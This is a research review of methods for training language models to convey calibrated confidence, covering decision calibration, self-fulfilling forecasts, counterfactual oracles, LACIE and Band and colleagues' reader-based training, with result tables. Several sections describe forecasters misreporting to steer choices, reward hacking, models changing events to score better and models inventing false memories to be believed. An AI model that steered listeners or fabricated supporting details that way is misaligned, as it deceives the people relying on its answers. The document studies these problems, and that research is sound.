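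Another approach is to require accuracy only where it affects decisions. Forecasts are decision-calibrated if they are right on average over the cases in which the receiver takes a given action. Suppose the judge gets equal numbers of 60% and 90% forecasts and convicts on both. If 75% of the defendants in each group are guilty, the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her, although neither figure is accurate. The same forecasts would mislead a judge who convicted only above 80%.

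*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a receiver who trusts such forecasts has no swap regret, meaning that she couldn't do better by following a rule such as "acquit whenever the forecast would have me convict". If the forecasts are slightly biased, any regret is correspondingly small.

The sender can still use decision-calibrated forecasts to pursue his own aims. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from past data which of these forecasts serve him best. With a single receiver, he does almost as well as a sender who knows the true probabilities and chooses from the same class of forecasts. Their examples are benign, such as a government that uses climate forecasts to influence which crops farmers plant, but the method works for any aim the sender has.

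Requiring full calibration wouldn't restrict the prosecutor further. Tang and colleagues show that any perfectly decision-calibrated forecaster can be converted into a fully calibrated one that gives the sender the same payoff. They also show that the sets of forecasts a perfectly calibrated forecaster can produce are exactly the sets of beliefs that some persuasion scheme can produce. Calibration therefore doesn't rule out any persuasion scheme available to a sender like the prosecutor.

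Small forecast errors can matter a great deal near a cut-off. In another example, the outcome is always 50% likely, and the receiver takes one action if the forecast is slightly below 50% and the other if it is slightly above. Both forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, but only one leads the receiver to take the action the sender wants.

### Beliefs that influence the event

In all these examples, the truth is the same whatever the listener believes. Band and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the question, the answer is independent of both the prompt and the generated text. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a patient's condition doesn't depend on the clinical note. It is less reasonable when the question is whether the patient will recover, because the doctor chooses the treatment after reading the note.

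Consider a crowdfunding campaign whose backers are more willing to pledge money if they expect it to succeed. Suppose that its chance of success is

$$q = 0.2 + 0.7b$$

where $b$ is the probability that potential backers assign to success after reading a model's forecast. The only self-consistent belief is $b = 0.2/0.3$, or about 0.667. If backers believe this, the campaign succeeds two times in three, and the expected log score is −0.637.

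If the model instead persuades them that success is 95% likely, the true chance rises to 86.5%. The expected score is then

$$0.865 \ln 0.95 + 0.135 \ln 0.05 \approx -0.449$$

This is much better, although the backers' belief is now 8.5 points too high. A belief of about 96% gives the best score. As with the bank run, the more predictable outcome improves the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. The speaker can reduce the remaining uncertainty here by changing the event, whereas with a fixed answer it could do so only by giving the listener better information.

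Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the effect of beliefs on outcomes is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at the edge of the scale. Under the Brier score, the best forecast can be off by as much as 10 points even when each extra 10 points of belief add only 2 points to the chance of the event. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that the best forecast typically differed from the true probabilities, with an average straight-line distance of 0.10 between the two sets of probabilities.

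### Remedies and their limits

**Holding the outcome fixed.** Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training procedures that treat the current chance of the event as given, fit the forecast to it and then repeat. If backers of the campaign start at 30%, the successive forecasts are 41%, 49% and 54%, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 67%. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes instead reinforces any text that earned a high score, even if it did so by changing the event.

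Oesterheld and colleagues present scores that keep yes-or-no forecasts close to accurate, but they show that any such score must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained this way might forecast badly at probabilities where accuracy earns little reward. Chan's alternative scores are part of a theoretical model that also includes audits.

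*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, an AI that only answers questions and is rewarded only when its answer stays hidden. Occasionally, an automatic system withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the answer against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram in which the real world has no path to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the world.

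However, the answer can be wrong for the people who do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw the forecast, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so if its usual profit was 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. In the crowdfunding example, if people who read nothing give the campaign a 30% chance, the oracle would forecast 41%. If readers believed that forecast, the true chance would rise to 49%.

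A prediction of what would happen if nobody saw it is sometimes the more useful answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings they can prove wrong by acting on them. It also describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to discard real ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version needs questions that an automatic system can check without anyone having seen the answer. A question about whether a treatment will work is therefore useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

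Training with a simulated listener has much the same effect. The listener model reads the text, but nobody who could influence the event does, so the speaker can't improve its score by changing the event. This protection might not carry over to deployment. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a forecaster could still come to influence events. A model trained entirely on past data might generalize differently once it has information that its forecasts have effects. Competition could also favor models that influence events, if developers or customers keep whichever model's forecasts score best in use.

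Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This removes its freedom of phrasing, which listener-aware training is supposed to improve, and a listed answer can still be self-fulfilling.

**Forecasting each possible response.** If a forecast affects the event only through what people do, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each action. For example, it can predict infections with and without social distancing. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but the forecasts for actions that nobody takes are never checked.

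Suppose that one treatment works 50% of the time and another works 25% of the time. A forecaster that reports this honestly leads the patient to choose the first, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it falsely says that the first works only 20% of the time, she chooses the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19 because the second treatment's result is easier to predict. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this kind of misreporting by a single forecaster.

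One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the listener, but someone has to specify what the listener values. Another is to occasionally choose actions at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being checked, but few people would accept a randomly chosen treatment.

Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the other's. If one of them steers the patient toward a more predictable treatment, both scores rise equally and it gains nothing. In a small simulation with eight actions, this training prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. The theory assumes that both forecasters have the same information, and Hudson has tested the method only in this simulation.

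*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes to remove the reward for predictability by estimating the remaining uncertainty and taking it out of the score. The score then penalizes only the gap between the forecast and the true frequency. This requires repeated cases, at least two for each action in the estimator for yes-or-no outcomes. Any self-consistent forecast then gets a perfect score, so pushing backers to 95% does not improve the score. But the uncertainty term also makes the prosecutor's scheme score worse than full disclosure. If the trainer can group cases only by the speaker's forecast, and not by what the speaker knew, the corrected score measures only calibration, and the prosecutor's scheme gets a perfect score.

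## Training experiment with a listener that accepts or rejects answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues applied the accept-or-reject reward to real language models in a method called LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence). The method covers implicit cues, such as tone and added detail, as well as explicitly stated confidence.

### Building the training data

The questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge quiz questions with an answer key. The researchers took 10,000 of them and had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write ten responses to each. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that reflected how confident the model was and why it believed its answer, which invited the model to justify itself even when it had no real justification. The researchers then used a second prompt to extract the short final answer from each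 response, and counted the response as right if this answer exactly matched a phrasing in the key.

Mistral-7B also played the listener. Its instructions were to pretend to know nothing about the world, and to accept an answer if it sounded confident and reject it otherwise. They came with two examples about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, in which the listener accepts a response that is "100% sure" and rejects one that is a random guess.

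The listener did not reliably set aside its own knowledge, and it accepted most responses written by the same model. The researchers therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder wherever its exact wording appeared in the response. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which evaluates science news by how much readers learn from it, found a similar problem with simulated readers. Models that simply answered the test questions were far too accurate and never indicated that they did not know an answer. Giving them a persona had little effect.

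The listener outputs a probability of accepting the response, and the researchers count the response as accepted if that probability is above 0.66, the median over the training data. The listener therefore accepts about half of the training responses, the more confident-sounding ones, regardless of how many are right. Training with this cut-off can teach a speaker to sound surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones, but not exactly how sure to sound.

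The researchers then ranked the four possible outcomes:

$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} \;>\; \text{right, rejected} \;>\; \text{wrong, accepted}$$

### One question through the pipeline

The paper illustrates the method with the question of who was Australia's first prime minister (Edmund Barton). In the table below, responses A to C follow the paper's illustration, while response D and the listener's probabilities are invented.

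| Response | Right? | Listener's probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very sure that it was Edmund Barton | Yes | 0.90 | Accept |
| B. Alfred Deakin, and claims to know this from reading | No | 0.80 | Accept |
| C. Edmund Barton, with 25% confidence | Yes | 0.20 | Reject |
| D. Alfred Deakin, but only a guess | No | 0.10 | Reject |

A and D tie for first place, so they don't form a training pair. The other combinations give five types of preference pair: A over B, A over C, C over B, D over B and D over C. The researchers cut each type down to the size of the rarest, 2,757 pairs, which left 13,785 in total.

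Preferring A to C teaches the speaker to sound more certain when it is right, and preferring D to B teaches it to sound less certain when it is wrong. Preferring A or C to B favors the right answer. Preferring D to C, as a fifth of the training pairs do, is odd because it favors a wrong answer over a right one. The listener rejects both, and the ranking counts rejecting a right answer as a mistake.

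In principle, this could teach the speaker to give wrong answers on purpose and express doubt about them, but there is little sign that it did. When the base version of Mistral-7B gave an answer, it was right 59% of the time before training and 60% after. The pairs do favor doubt, however, because the response the listener rejected is preferred in two of the three types where the listener's decisions differ.

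The last step is DPO, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers trained the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. As a control, they also trained speakers with preferences based only on correctness, ignoring the listener.

### Results with the simulated listener

The researchers tested the speakers on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions, using the same Mistral-7B listener that had labeled the training data. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. A response counts as an abstention if it contains no answer, such as "I don't know". The table shows results for the base versions.

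| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13.2% |
| | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 9.6% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
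| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12.2% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 32.8% |

On average, LACIE raised AUROC by 20.7 points over the untrained base models and by 13.3 points over training on correctness alone. The ECE figures exclude abstentions and weight all bins equally, so they differ from the usual measure.

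On 1,000 questions, the listener accepted about 250 wrong answers from Mistral-7B before this training and 109 after LACIE. Training on correctness alone achieved most of that reduction, bringing the number down to 139. Both kinds of training also led the listener to accept fewer right answers, down from 370 to about 252 with LACIE and 258 with correctness only. LACIE did separate right answers from wrong ones much better than correctness-only training across the whole range of confidence.

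The results are mixed for chat models, which are closer to what people use. LACIE raised the Mistral chat model's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.79, while training on correctness alone lowered it to 0.57. For the Llama 3 8B chat model, LACIE and correctness training had similar AUROC (0.72 and 0.71), ECE (0.12 and 0.11) and precision (0.70 for both), but LACIE had much better recall.

Prompting Llama 3 70B for a confidence percentage gave an AUROC of 0.69, an ECE of 0.09 and a precision of 0.83, compared with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.79 for the LACIE-trained chat model. The researchers caution that the prompted percentages cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make ECE look good when a model is usually right. Still, these results give little reason to prefer LACIE to a prompt for the largest chat model they tested.

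The results also depended on the listener. With Llama 3 8B as the listener, training raised Mistral-7B's AUROC to 0.65 instead of 0.74, though ECE fell to 0.06.

**Abstention.** LACIE made the base models abstain on a quarter to a third of the questions, mostly hard ones, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. The untrained Mistral-7B had correctly answered 33% of the questions that the trained model abstained on and 62% of the rest. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

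In one example, the question was which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The untrained model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained one replied that it wasn't familiar with her work. Abstentions like this lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy over all questions from 55% to 45%.

To test whether the training transferred to other questions, the researchers evaluated Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Specially trained judge models rated how truthful and how informative each answer was.

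| Training | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

"I don't know" generally scores zero for informativeness, so extra abstentions probably explain at most about 9 points of the 28-point gain in truthfulness. Hedging may explain some of the rest if the judge is more lenient towards false claims that the model says it is unsure of.

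### The test with people

A speaker trained and tested on the same simulated listener might have learned only that listener's quirks. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore showed people responses to 100 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Mistral-7B, before and after LACIE training. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly before this training and 50 that it had answered wrongly, spread evenly over the simulated listener's range of confidence.

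Five annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a trivia game in which the responses came from a "teammate". They accepted or rejected each one, without looking anything up. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told them to reject anything less than 50% likely to be right, and gave them this scoring table:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −1 |
| Reject | −0.5 | +1 |

The score didn't affect the annotators' pay. The stated 50% rule doesn't quite match these points, which make accepting worthwhile only above a probability of 4/7. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew, which left 79 responses from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

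| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Remaining responses | 10 | 24 |

Training the speaker reduced the number of wrong answers the annotators accepted by 47%, a statistically significant drop, and the number of right answers they accepted by only one. Precision rose from 0.49 to 0.64. In the simulated test, the listener had accepted many fewer right answers after the speaker was trained.

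If the remaining responses were all wrong answers or abstentions that the annotators were right to reject, the annotators earned 6 points on the untrained model's responses and 33.5 on the trained model's. Rejecting every response would have earned them 23.5 and 22.5 points, respectively. So they would have done better to reject all the untrained model's responses, while the trained model's wording helped them.

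This is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to one simulated listener, but the test was small. The annotators also saw no responses from the speaker trained on correctness alone, so the test can't show how much the listener contributed.

The workers also had to pass a screening test by giving the expected decisions on four obvious examples, two confident and two clearly unconfident. The researchers removed anyone who later failed similar checks. These checks screened out careless workers, but they may also have screened out people who distrust a confident tone.

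### Exposure to steering

The listener can't see the answer, so it judges only how the response sounds. Suppose a response reads "It was [name removed]. I remember learning this in school." The listener is equally likely to accept it whether the missing name is Barton, the correct answer, or Deakin, because the text it sees is the same. The response is checked against the answer key only afterwards. If the listener accepts, the response ranks at the top with Barton's name and at the bottom with Deakin's.

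Training therefore encourages the speaker to mention school when its answer is probably right, but not when it is probably wrong. Training does not penalize the claim about school for being false. If the listener accepts "Barton. I remember learning this in school" and rejects "Barton, but I could be mistaken", DPO favors the first, even though the speaker never went to school and could be mistaken. This is steering, because the made-up memory is not evidence about Australian history.

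To see what the speakers had learned, the researchers coded 100 responses without knowing which model had written each one. On right answers, the trained model gave slightly more details than the untrained one. On wrong answers, it gave fewer details, hedged more and sometimes abstained, whereas the untrained model rarely hedged and never abstained. The trained model also stated its confidence explicitly more often, including when it was low, as in "I'm 20% confident".

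When the trained model was right, it sometimes sounded more authoritative than the untrained one. Both models correctly gave December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The untrained model wrote that it was confident because it remembered reading about the event in school, while the trained model claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Neither reason helps someone check the answer.

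Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found the invented backstories both before and after training. They acknowledge that LACIE ideally makes these backstories rarer in wrong answers but does nothing to make them true, and suggest that the same procedure could penalize them. They also note that confident responses often stress how easy or obvious the question is, which may help get right answers accepted in the short term but could annoy users. They treat this mainly as a matter of politeness, but a person told that a question is obvious may also be less likely to doubt the answer.

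The researchers didn't check whether the added details were true, so the extra detail on right answers could be real knowledge or convincing invention. TriviaQA comes with source documents for its questions, so they could have checked at least some of these claims.

The results also offer a good defense of LACIE. People accepted about as many of the speaker's right answers after training as before, whereas they should have accepted more if training had mainly made the speaker more persuasive. Its wrong answers became less convincing, both to the simulated listener and to people. Most of the visible change was in hedging and abstention, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that had learned to oversell. A false memory attached to a right answer still leaves the reader with a true belief about the question, and whether that counts as manipulation is a separate dispute.

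LACIE also gave the speaker little opportunity to exploit the listener. Mistral-7B wrote all the responses before training began, so the speaker could not try new wordings and keep those that worked. Reinforcement learning against a simulated listener allows this, and speakers in other experiments have exploited their listeners.

These were open models available in 2024, and the listener was one of the smallest. A more capable speaker could invent better details and might guess more accurately which ones a reader would check. The mild changes in 100 responses are therefore weak evidence about what the same reward would do to a current model.

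### Replication, criticism and alternatives

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained three newer models with LACIE as a comparison for its own method. Training used HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives averages over five test datasets.

| Model | ECE: untrained | ECE: LACIE | ECE: ConfTuner | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: LACIE | AUROC: ConfTuner |
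|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

LACIE helped all three models, but far less than in the original experiment. When the models had to describe their confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a percentage, LACIE's average AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Llama and Qwen, this was worse than with no training.

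The comparison is not entirely fair to LACIE, because it scores the confidence that models state, while LACIE trains them on the confidence that a listener perceives. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o estimate the confidence implied by freely worded answers, but they reported this only for ConfTuner and the untrained model. They mainly criticize LACIE for relying on a model to judge which responses sound confident, a judgment they consider inaccurate.

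ConfTuner does without a listener. It takes the probability $q_i$ that the model will write each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100, and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the expected Brier score of the percentage the model writes. Li and colleagues proved that the model minimizes it by always writing the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The method needed only 2,000 responses, compared with 100,000 for LACIE. It gives the speaker no reason to invent a memory, but it doesn't penalize one either.

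Training on a listener's reaction is still unusual. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* covers 53 papers on how models express uncertainty in words. Researchers rely on prompting in 78% of them, and the survey names only four that use reinforcement learning or preference training, including LACIE and the method of Band and colleagues.

Overconfidence, the problem that LACIE addressed, has persisted. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components. These components respond to the answer the model has selected, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

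Several later methods match the speaker's words to its own uncertainty instead of to a listener's belief. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning, has a stronger model write answers that express a matching degree of doubt, and trains the original model to imitate them. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence. The effect depended heavily on the model. After training, Mistral-7B stated 40–50% confidence for most questions, while Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. Such methods remove the reward for influencing a listener, but any error in the speaker's internal confidence carries over into its answers.

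*LoVeC* (2025) comes closer to checking the details that LACIE ignored. It applies DPO to longer texts and scores confidence and factuality sentence by sentence. GPT-4o checks the facts and labels the preference pairs. In principle, such a checker could catch false supporting details as well as false answers. Results were only slightly worse when the model labeled its own outputs, but a model that gets a fact wrong in its output could also label that error as correct.

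*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) edits the speaker's text instead of training the speaker. It treats perceived confidence as a distribution of probabilities because readers interpret the same phrase differently. LACIE's listener gives a single number, which hides this disagreement. The method estimates how confident a response sounds, corrects the average using past right and wrong answers, looks up hedging phrases that should convey the corrected confidence, and has a model rewrite the response with them. It reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit it. However, the phrase ratings came from language models rather than human readers.

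*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also uses an editing step, and the editor's prompt forbids adding factual content that wasn't in the original sentence. An editor that follows this rule can't make an answer more convincing by inventing a memory. But the prompt also requires the editor to keep all the existing content, so a memory that the speaker already invented would stay in.

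## Training experiment that scores a reader's forecasts from long texts

LACIE's listener accepts or rejects one short answer. People also ask models for longer texts, such as a paragraph about a novel or a patient's case report, and later use them to answer their own questions. A paragraph makes many claims, so it has no single level of confidence and is rarely right or wrong as a whole. Band and colleagues therefore score the predictions a reader makes after reading the text.

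### Calibration relative to a reader

The definition of linguistic calibration involves a prompt $q$, the text $z$ that the model writes in reply, a question $x$ that the reader faces later, and the true answer $y$. For example, a doctor might ask for a case report, read it, and then have to diagnose the patient. The reader is a function $f$ that takes the question and the text and assigns a probability to every possible answer. A model is linguistically calibrated with respect to $f$ if these forecasts are calibrated.

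Forecasts over several answers can be calibrated in a stronger or a weaker sense. Distribution calibration, the strongest, concerns the whole forecast. Suppose that after many case reports the doctor puts 60% on condition A, 30% on B and 10% on C. The diagnosis should then turn out to be A in 60% of those cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. Classwise calibration checks the probabilities for each answer separately. Confidence calibration, the weakest, concerns only the answer that the reader thinks most likely:

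$$\Pr\bigl(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{its probability is } \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

Confidence calibration is enough for a reader who either acts on her top answer or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. A doctor who is treating A and deciding whether to guard against C too needs a stronger kind, because the 10% probability given to C could be badly wrong. The training reward is designed to produce distribution calibration, but the main tests measure the ECE of the top answer, so they check only confidence calibration, the weakest kind.

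### Turning frequencies into confidence statements

The speaker is Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. It rarely states its confidence in long texts, so reinforcement learning would have few such statements to reinforce. Band and colleagues therefore start with a stage called summary distillation.

The researchers took 10,000 TriviaQA questions and had a language model reword each one as an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a paragraph about the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each prompt. Claude 2 then merged them into one summary and added a confidence statement to each claim, based on how many of the eight paragraphs agreed on it. If six of them named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give it a 75% chance. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to write such summaries directly.

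This stage does not check the claims against the truth. If Llama makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, the summary will state it with certainty. The aim is only to put the speaker's credence into words, which is apparently hard for models to do unaided. *SelfReflect* (2025) measures how well a single text sums up all the answers a model might give, and found that models can produce an honest summary if several independent answers are drawn first.

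### Rewarding the reader's forecast

In the second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, the speaker writes a paragraph for each of 40,000 other prompts. A reader forecasts the answer to the original question, and PPO trains the speaker on the log probability the reader gives the true answer.

Calling a large model for every paragraph would be expensive, so a surrogate reader made of two smaller models produces the forecasts. For a given question, one model, with 3 billion parameters, lists every answer the paragraph mentions. The other, a further-trained copy of the first-stage speaker, assigns a probability to each. The researchers trained both to imitate forecasts by Claude 2, which they had instructed to ignore its prior knowledge of the answer.

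The full reward for a paragraph is

$$\ln f(x,z)_y \;-\; 5\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr| \;+\; 5 \;-\; 0.1\,\ln\frac{\pi(z|q)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(z|q)}$$

The second term penalizes forecasts that don't add up to 100%. The last term is the KL penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. Band and colleagues found that adding the constant 5 reduced reward hacking, although a constant doesn't change which paragraph scores best. They also replace any probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001, so a single confident mistake can't produce an unlimited penalty.

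One published example is the paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel. The trained model gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%. Suppose the surrogate extracts all four and takes the percentages literally. They add up to 100%, so the total incurs no penalty. The right answer is *Treasure Island*, so the reward before the KL penalty is ln 0.75 + 5 = 4.71. If the paragraph is 20 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one, the KL penalty subtracts 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, which leaves 4.41.

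The table compares this paragraph with one that flatly names *Treasure Island*, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Paragraph | *Treasure Island* is right | *Oz* is right | An unnamed book is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% | 4.71 | 3.10 | −4.21 |
| *Treasure Island*, with certainty | 5.00 | −4.21 | −4.21 |

If the stated percentages are accurate, the hedged paragraph earns 3.89 on average and the flat one 2.70.

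The last column also shows a weakness. The surrogate gives zero probability to any answer that the paragraph doesn't mention, so if the truth is an unnamed book, the speaker gets −4.21 even if it gave low probabilities to the books it named. Suppose the speaker has one guess that is 60% likely to be right and no idea what else the answer could be. If it writes "60%", the forecast adds up to only 60% and the expected reward is −0.99, compared with 1.32 if it claims certainty. Band and colleagues' proof that the reward is strictly proper assumes that the forecast can cover every possible answer, but a short paragraph can't list them all.

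The speaker can do even better by naming plausible rivals, as the trained model does. Five of the published examples list rival answers. In four of them, the probabilities of the named answers add up to 100%, while the paragraph about *Treasure Island* leaves some probability unassigned. Readers would be better informed if the model also gave the probability that none of its suggestions was right.

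### Results with simulated readers

Claude 2 was also the reader in the main tests, again instructed to ignore its own knowledge. The researchers tested the speaker on held-out TriviaQA questions and, without further training, on three other sets: Jeopardy (also general knowledge), SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts).

The main comparison is a version of Llama trained with PPO to include the correct answer, with no reward for conveying confidence. The others include the first-stage model, Claude's summaries of eight fresh paragraphs, and GPT-4 with eight example summaries in its prompt. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

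| Speaker | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correctness reward | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.1%, 0.359 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 |
| Llama, first stage only | 61.0%, 0.166 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 |
| Llama, both stages | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Summaries of eight paragraphs | 63.7%, 0.112 | 64.5%, 0.104 | 57.9%, 0.295 | 40.4%, 0.374 |
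| GPT-4 with example summaries | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 |

After both stages, Llama is as accurate as the version trained only for correctness, and is far better calibrated. It is also about as well calibrated as GPT-4 on three of the four sets, although GPT-4 has much more factual knowledge.

Only part of the gap between the first and third rows is due to the reader's forecasts. The researchers assigned 100% confidence to every answer from models that don't hedge, so the ECE in the first row is the error rate. More than three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA comes from the first stage, which doesn't use a reader. The second stage lowers ECE by a further 35% on TriviaQA, 46% on Jeopardy and 32% on SciQ, but by only 12% on BioASQ. The model is right 39% of the time on BioASQ with an ECE of 0.34, so it must still be very overconfident there.

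The second stage does more than help Llama imitate the summaries. After this stage, Llama's ECE on SciQ is well below that of the summaries, which take eight paragraphs and a call to Claude to produce. But it adds both a reader and an answer key, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depends on having a reader. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model whose stated confidence is trained directly using an answer key, a method Damani and colleagues later used.

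A model can get a low ECE by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, so Band and colleagues also plotted the trained model's accuracy against its confidence. The model used a wide range of confidence levels, which roughly matched its accuracy.

In the hardest test, the models did a task that wasn't in their training: writing short biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia. Claude split each biography into separate claims, discarded the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. When a claim stated its confidence as a percentage, Claude used that number. It interpreted phrases with the help of a list from a human study, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%.

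| Speaker | Claims that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, correctness reward | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama, first stage only | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Llama, both stages | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.210 |

The second stage improved calibration across whole biographies, although its reward had covered only one question per paragraph. The improvement is encouraging but small. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from vagueness, since Band and colleagues note that the calibrated models make more claims that are correct but imprecise.

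### The test with people

Crowdworkers read paragraphs that three of the models generated for 1,008 TriviaQA questions. For each paragraph, they recorded how much confidence the text expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right.

| Speaker | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with Claude as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correctness reward | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.367 |
| Llama, first stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.166 |
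| Llama, both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

The human and simulated results are close, so the speaker learned more than the quirks of its surrogate. The benefit of the second stage is less certain with people than with Claude, because the 95% confidence intervals for the last two models (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145) overlap slightly.

People and Claude agreed much less about individual paragraphs. For the fully trained model, the correlation between their confidence readings was 0.63. Two people reading the same paragraph agreed better, with a correlation of 0.89, though this figure comes from about 5% of the sample. People and Claude had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 on whether the top answer was right (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

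These figures probably overstate agreement somewhat. Of 117 workers, 32 passed a first test, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second test of about an hour. They later dropped five of the 15, along with their labels, because their agreement with Claude had fallen below a kappa of 0.40. All five had perfect scores on the second test, so they may have grown careless, but some may have interpreted ambiguous paragraphs differently from Claude.

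A larger limitation is that the workers didn't report what they believed. They saw the true answer alongside the paragraph and were told to interpret the text literally, with examples that all used percentages. The test therefore shows that people can find the confidence stated in a paragraph and that this confidence is fairly well calibrated, but not that a reader who didn't know the answer would adopt that confidence. LACIE's human test was much smaller but came closer to measuring induced belief, because its annotators had to decide whether to accept an answer.

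### Exposure to steering

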